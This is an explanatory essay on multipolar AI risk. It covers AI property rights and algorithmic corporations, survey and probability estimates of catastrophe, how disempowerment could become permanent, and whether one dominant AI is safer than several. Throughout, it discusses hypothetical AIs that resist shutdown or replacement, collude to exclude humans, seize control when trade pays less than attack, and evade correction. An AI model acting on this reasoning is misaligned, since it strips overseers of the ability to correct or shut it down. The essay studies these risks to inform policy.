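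A legal system can protect some groups while robbing others. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. The federal government drove most of the Cherokee out in 1838 anyway, and other Americans kept trusting their own property deeds. AIs could similarly distinguish their own property from that of humans, and taking human property might then pose very little risk to the legal system that protects the AIs.

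Mohseni objects that somebody has to enforce the law after humans have lost the power to do so. If another AI enforces it, people depend on that AI's goals. If each AI obeys the law because of how its developers built it, its obedience is a form of alignment. Law could still make alignment easier, since an AI that reliably respects property doesn't have to understand everything people value.

### Letting AIs own property

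Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They think current law pushes humans and misaligned AIs into a prisoner's dilemma. A company that owns an AI sharing 40% of its goals would rather replace it with one sharing 80%. The AI can't pursue its own goals if the company replaces it, so it has a reason to resist, which gives people even more reason to shut it down.

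The most obvious legal remedies would do little to protect humans from powerful AIs. Threatening to punish an AI adds little if it already expects to be shut down. A promise never to shut it down is hard to believe, because people could withdraw the promise later. A right not to be shut down would also benefit the AI mainly at human expense. A contract in which the two sides agreed not to destroy each other would not work either, because the side that was destroyed could not sue.

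Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on ordinary trade. An AI might sell a cancer treatment in return for computing power it could use as it liked, and a court could enforce that deal. Each trade would make both sides a little richer, and an AI that attacked humans would lose all its future trades. Suppose an AI would gain 50 units by seizing control and earns 5 units a year from trade. If it values each year's earnings at 95% of the previous year's, trading indefinitely is worth 100 units, so it prefers peace.

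If human help became less useful and trade brought only 2 units a year, trade would be worth 40, and the AI would gain by attacking. This is Mohseni's main reply, and Salib and Goldstein partly accept it. They set aside the most capable AIs, which, they write, "may simply not need anything from humans". They think trade could keep the peace for longer than many people expect, but they don't consider these rights a complete solution.

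AIs that own property could also use it to gain power. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a compromise, an "algorithmic corporation" that AIs would run and identifiable humans would own. It could hold money, sign contracts and pay damages. Every legal action would need a digital certificate linking it to the corporation, so if the corporation broke the law, the authorities could trace its human owners and seize its assets.

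Arbel and colleagues expect these corporations to restrain each other. An AI that tried to seize power would threaten the trade the others relied on, so they would have a reason to stop it. This would work well against a single rebel, but not if the corporations agreed among themselves to leave humans out, as the AIs in Yudkowsky's argument do.

Human ownership also weakens the peace that Salib and Goldstein hope for. An owner could close a corporation and take all its money, so the AIs running it might have little to lose by rebelling. Arbel and colleagues suggest that sensible owners would let their AIs spend some of the profits on their own goals, as a kind of salary. If the corporations became too rich, voters could tax them, share out the money and keep AI out of critical industries. That would require governments to keep answering to voters, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt they would.

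### AIs that want only so much

Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that an AI that didn't need people would lose a motive to harm them as well as a motive to cooperate with them, so it might leave them alone. If the AI has limited wants and people mainly want a comfortable life, it can provide that life with a small share of its resources, and it would lose more from a war than it could gain.

Mohseni agrees that people would keep what they had if an AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything of theirs. But it could harm them without a war by driving land and energy prices above what they could afford. An AI that wanted as much computing power as possible would keep raising those prices, though one that wanted to run one research station would hardly affect them.

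People may also want to be able to correct an AI, which is harder to satisfy than a wish for comfort. Even an AI with limited goals would lose something if people changed those goals. Mohseni calculates that it accepts their control only if its alignment is at least

*ρg* / (*ρg* + *c*)

where *ρ* is the chance that people would use their control to correct it, *g* is how fully it achieves its goal, and *c* is how much people value control compared with consumption. If *g* is 1 and *c* is 0.5, the AI needs an alignment of about 0.17 when the chance of correction is 10%, and 0.64 when it is 90%. The more effective human oversight is, the more an AI has to care about people to accept it. Unlike the requirement for insatiable AIs, though, this one doesn't rise with capability.

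Barnett's argument therefore gives more reason to think that people might live comfortably than that they would stay in charge. It is also weaker when there are several powerful AIs. An AI that wanted only a thousand solar farms might stop building once it had them, if nothing threatened them. But if a neighboring AI were building an army, the first AI would have a reason to acquire more land, energy and factories for defense, some of which might belong to people.

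## How likely this path is, and whether one dominant AI would be worse

Nobody can measure the probability of multipolar failure, because it has never happened and little in history resembles it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that even estimates of the overall odds of AI wiping out humanity have no scientific basis. Researchers still make estimates, which at least show how much they disagree and why.

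### What researchers have estimated

The survey that comes closest to the question is now old. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI Existential Risk Scenarios*, reported answers that 75 researchers gave in 2020. They had contacted 135 people, most of them at organizations working on AI safety or governance. Each respondent assumed that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They then estimated how likely each of these scenarios was to be the cause:

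- A single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Several AIs learn to seek influence and later fail catastrophically, as in one of Christiano's stories.
- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure, as in Christiano's other story, and people permanently lose some influence over the future.
- Humans fight a war that would not have been catastrophic without AI.
- Somebody deliberately misuses AI.

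The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other scenarios". The averages for the five were higher, at 15% to 18% each, so Christiano's two stories together received about twice as much probability as the scenario with a single dominant AI.

Individual researchers disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave the single-AI scenario 5% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one researcher. Their median confidence in these answers was 2 on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 6 (certainty). But 69% said they now considered the single-AI scenario less likely than when they entered the field.

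Respondents were told to assume a catastrophe, so these percentages are each scenario's share of the overall risk. If the overall chance of catastrophe were 10%, a scenario with a 15% share would have a 1.5% chance. The definition of catastrophe was also loose enough to include a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI could have prevented. The survey took place two years before ChatGPT came out.

Later surveys have mostly asked about the total risk. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, half of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of extinction, or of similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the framing of the question, which also combined two very different outcomes. AI Impacts lists destructive competition as a separate path to catastrophe, but we can't tell from these answers how much of the risk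 comes from it.

No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have estimated the risk from one dominant AI separately from the risk from many AIs. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) noted a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median estimate was 10% if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, and 2% if it progresses slowly. These estimates don't cover a future in which everyone lives comfortably but people no longer make any decisions.

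Another of the panel's forecasts is closer to a gradual loss of power. Eight of the world's ten largest economies are democracies. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight will become authoritarian by 2040. But machines might not end up in control, because citizens could lose power to human rulers who stay in charge of the machines.

A few people have compared the two paths directly. In *My Theory of Change for Working in AI Healthtech*, written in 2024, Critch gave a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first AGIs and die out. He gave a further 50% chance that humanity would avoid this but gradually give up control of the Earth to AI, and die out that way by about 2050. These outcomes don't overlap, so the total chance of extinction from the two is 85%. If humanity avoids the first, the chance of the second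 is 77% (50 divided by 65).

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson takes the opposite view, guessing that well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely to disempower everyone than the more familiar dangers are to occur. He and Critch define the gradual path somewhat differently, but they also disagree about how people will act. Davidson expects the powerful to protect themselves, while Critch expects a growing minority to accept that machines will replace humanity. Based on his own conversations, Critch guesses that 1% to 10% of AI developers already accept this.

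In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave a 70% to 80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. He thinks the most likely future is a mixture, in which people become somewhat disempowered and then either fail to align a more powerful AI or lose to a faster takeover. Asking experts to choose between a gradual and a sudden path would hide views like his.

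### Multiplying the premises

Another way to estimate the risk is to assign a probability to each premise of an argument and multiply the probabilities. Joe Carlsmith did this with six premises about AIs that seek power. According to Longterm Wiki's *Carlsmith's Six-Premise Argument*, he first estimated about a 5% risk of catastrophe by 2070 and later raised it to more than 10%.

The table applies the method to the five premises of the multipolar argument. All the numbers are invented to show how the calculation works.

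| Premise | Overall chance | In a fiercely competitive world | In a cautious world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several powers are comparable | 70% | 95% | 45% |
| Their owners don't agree to slow down | 70% | 95% | 45% |
| Competition moves control to machines | 60% | 90% | 30% |
| Humans lack leverage | 50% | 85% | 15% |
| The loss is permanent | 40% | 75% | 5% |
| **All five together** | **6%** | **52%** | **0.05%** |

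Multiplying the overall chances gives about 6%. Now suppose we don't know which of the two worlds we live in and consider them equally likely. Each premise keeps the same overall chance, since 70% is halfway between 95% and 45%, but the chance that all five are true is the average of 52% and almost zero, or about 26%. The 6% figure is less than a quarter of that because simple multiplication ignores that the premises tend to be true together.

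If one premise is true, another can also become less likely. For instance, if rival AIs bid for human help, humans might keep more leverage in a world with several powers, and the chance that all five premises are true could be below 6%. Depending on how the premises are related, their five overall chances are compatible with a combined chance anywhere from 0% to 40%.

The remedy is to estimate the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true. Multiplying the estimates then gives the right answer even if the premises are related. Someone who thinks the loss of control has a 40% chance of being permanent might say 70% after imagining that humans have already lost all their leverage. But people find it hard to imagine that four unlikely things have happened and then judge the fifth on that basis. They also tend to avoid numbers close to 100%, so a longer list of premises usually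 produces a lower answer. Five premises at 80% each give a combined probability of 33%, and ten give 11%.

The third premise is different because any of several routes would make it true. Suppose displacement has a 30% chance, selection 20%, collusion 10% and war 20%. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 60%, as in the table. Ruling out war would lower this to 50% and the final answer from about 6% to 5%. Showing that humans would always keep enough leverage would reduce the answer to zero for every route that depends on leverage.

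Related routes lower the final estimate, unlike related premises, which raise it. If selection, collusion and war could happen only in worlds where displacement was already happening, the chance of at least one route would be 30% instead of 60%, and the final estimate would be about 3%. Leverage offers little protection in a war, so the fourth premise could be left out of the war route, which would double that route's contribution from about 2% to 4%.

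### When a loss becomes permanent

In this kind of calculation, doubling the chance that the loss is permanent doubles the result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines what permanence would require and distinguishes three outcomes that people often confuse: human extinction, a collapse from which survivors can never rebuild a viable civilization, and permanent disempowerment, in which people might still be healthy and very comfortable. Evidence that AI could cause one of these is not evidence that it could cause the others. Because people live all over the world and some rely little on modern infrastructure, a process that destroyed every government would not kill everyone without some further mechanism.

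Dependence on AI is also different from permanent disempowerment. Suppose AI runs a country's power grid, and the engineers who used to run it have retired. The country depends on the AI, but it could train new engineers in a few years. The loss of control becomes permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain it. An AI might keep the trainees out of the control rooms, or the country might keep its AI on because it expects a rival to invade as soon as the AI is off. If the rival faced the same problem, the two countries could remove the second obstacle by agreeing to switch off their AIs together.

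People who have lost control can't easily tell whether the loss is permanent. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia in 1940, and for most of the next fifty years an Estonian could reasonably have thought that independence was gone forever. Estonia regained it in 1991. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Anyone who claims that a loss is permanent has to explain what would keep blocking recovery. For AI, the strongest candidate for such an obstacle is probably a police force and army of machines that no human can command.

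Duvenaud compares humanity's possible future to that of the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Nobody had to kill them to take away their power. Parliament ended the House of Lords' veto over most laws in 1911, and the Lords have never got it back, though many aristocratic families are still rich.

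Disempowerment could still lead to extinction later. Duvenaud imagines a long period in which people live in luxury while the machine economy grows around them, until land or energy becomes scarce. It might then seem selfish for a few dozen humans to occupy an acre that could support millions of digital minds. This scarcity could come suddenly. If machines used 1% of the world's land and doubled their share every year, they would need all of it in less than seven years. Duvenaud admits he has no decisive argument against humans keeping a small share forever, but thinks they would be very vulnerable.

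Estimates of the risk should therefore include futures without any disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki add the probability of a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers to the probability of a permanent loss without a catastrophe. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and that humanity would recover in four out of five cases. The chance of a catastrophe without recovery is then 2%. If gradual disempowerment without a catastrophe has a 4% chance, the total risk is 6%, and a forecast that counted only mass deaths would leave out most of it.

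### Whether many powers are safer than one

People who want to avoid multipolar failure might conclude that one power should be in charge. Whether a single power would be safer depends partly on how many AIs have to be aligned. Suppose each AI has an 80% chance of being aligned with people in general. The table shows the chance that humans stay safe under three assumptions.

| What keeps humans safe | One AI | Five AIs that go wrong independently | Five AIs that share every flaw |
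|---|---|---|---|
| Every AI must be aligned | 80% | 33% | 80% |
| Most must be aligned | 80% | 94% | 80% |
| One aligned AI is enough | 80% | Over 99.9% | 80% |

The first row applies if any one AI could release a deadly virus before the others reacted. The last row applies if a single loyal AI could expose a plot and people could then stop it. In the middle row, where the stronger side wins, several AIs look safer than one only because each is probably aligned. If each had only a 40% chance of being aligned, five would keep humans safe 32% of the time, compared with 40% for one. The table also leaves out displacement, which could disempower people even if all five AIs were loyal to their owners.

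*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on decentralized AI, argues for dividing control of advanced AI among several powers. If one organization controls it all, a single accident or theft can be disastrous for everyone. That organization can impose its values permanently, and ruthless people have a strong incentive to seek its leadership. It will probably test its AI less thoroughly than many rivals and outsiders would, so a deceptive AI is more likely to go unnoticed. With several powers, the others can survive one power's mistake and resist its abuses.

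Even trying to create a single power could be dangerous, because it gives rivals the motive for an early attack that Fearon described. Once it existed, it might end arms races, but the race to create it could be most dangerous in its last stage.

The essay concedes that several powers could spread biological and computer weapons to many more people, that any of them might attempt a takeover, and that all of them could get stuck in a race that nobody wants. It claims only that a multipolar future might be the lesser evil and deserves more study.

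Those who favor a central authority consider these concessions decisive. Bostrom thinks private restraint is useless against whatever spreads fastest, but he also accepts that if a singleton goes wrong, all of civilization goes wrong with it.

A commenter on Critch's healthtech essay proposed a more limited kind of central control, in which a government would take over its country's AI companies. It would merge them into a single secure project, keep the most capable models away from the public, and stop researchers from leaving to found competitors. The commenter also saw serious risks in this, since spies could steal the models, news of the project could push other countries to race, and the government could use the AI to design weapons. A national takeover would end the race only within that country.

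The same commenter doubted that governments could enforce a worldwide ban. As methods improved, dangerous AI would need less computing power, so inspectors would have to move from large data centers to small ones and eventually to home computers. Another participant answered that even a one-year pause would substantially improve humanity's chances. Both may be right, since a ban that couldn't last forever might still give people time to make AI safer.

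Supporters of a multipolar future recommend building protection into many separate systems. One method is to give each program only the access its job requires, so that someone who breaks into a hospital's appointment software can't reach its drug pumps. The Foresight essay also recommends letting more outsiders test new models, developing specialized AIs for science instead of one general agent, and giving people personal AIs that negotiate for them. Such AIs might solve some coordination problems without a central authority. For example, 10,000 households could each promise to help pay for a flood barrier if enough others did the same, and their AIs could work out the terms in an afternoon.

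These measures would do more against accidents and takeovers than against displacement, because a secure hospital can still replace its doctors with machines. Critch's proposal addresses displacement more directly. He wants industries that serve people rather than machines, such as health care, farming and education, to become rich and influential enough to lobby for human interests. A reader asked how these industries could keep their influence once humans had no economic, political or military power. Critch answered that humans would have to keep some of that power, and that he gives humans only about a 15% chance of surviving.

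Good and bad outcomes seem possible with either one dominant AI or many competing ones. CFG's *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios for policymakers, gives each scenario two endings and assigns no probabilities. In one ending, a group of researchers removes the safeguards from a freely available model, and hackers use uncensored versions to overwhelm small companies and local governments. In another, a handful of firms control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them.

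A single misaligned AI would probably be worse than several rivals, because nobody would be left to oppose it. But a single authority that answered to people could be better, since it could stop arms races and the competition that pushes people out of decisions. We would have to choose that authority before knowing whether it would answer to people, and might be unable to replace it afterward. These risks favor giving a common authority a few narrow powers, such as inspecting the largest data centers, and leaving everything else to separate governments and companies. Under any arrangement, countries could also keep enough trained people and working equipment to run hospitals, power grids and armies without AI, so that they could still reverse a mistake.
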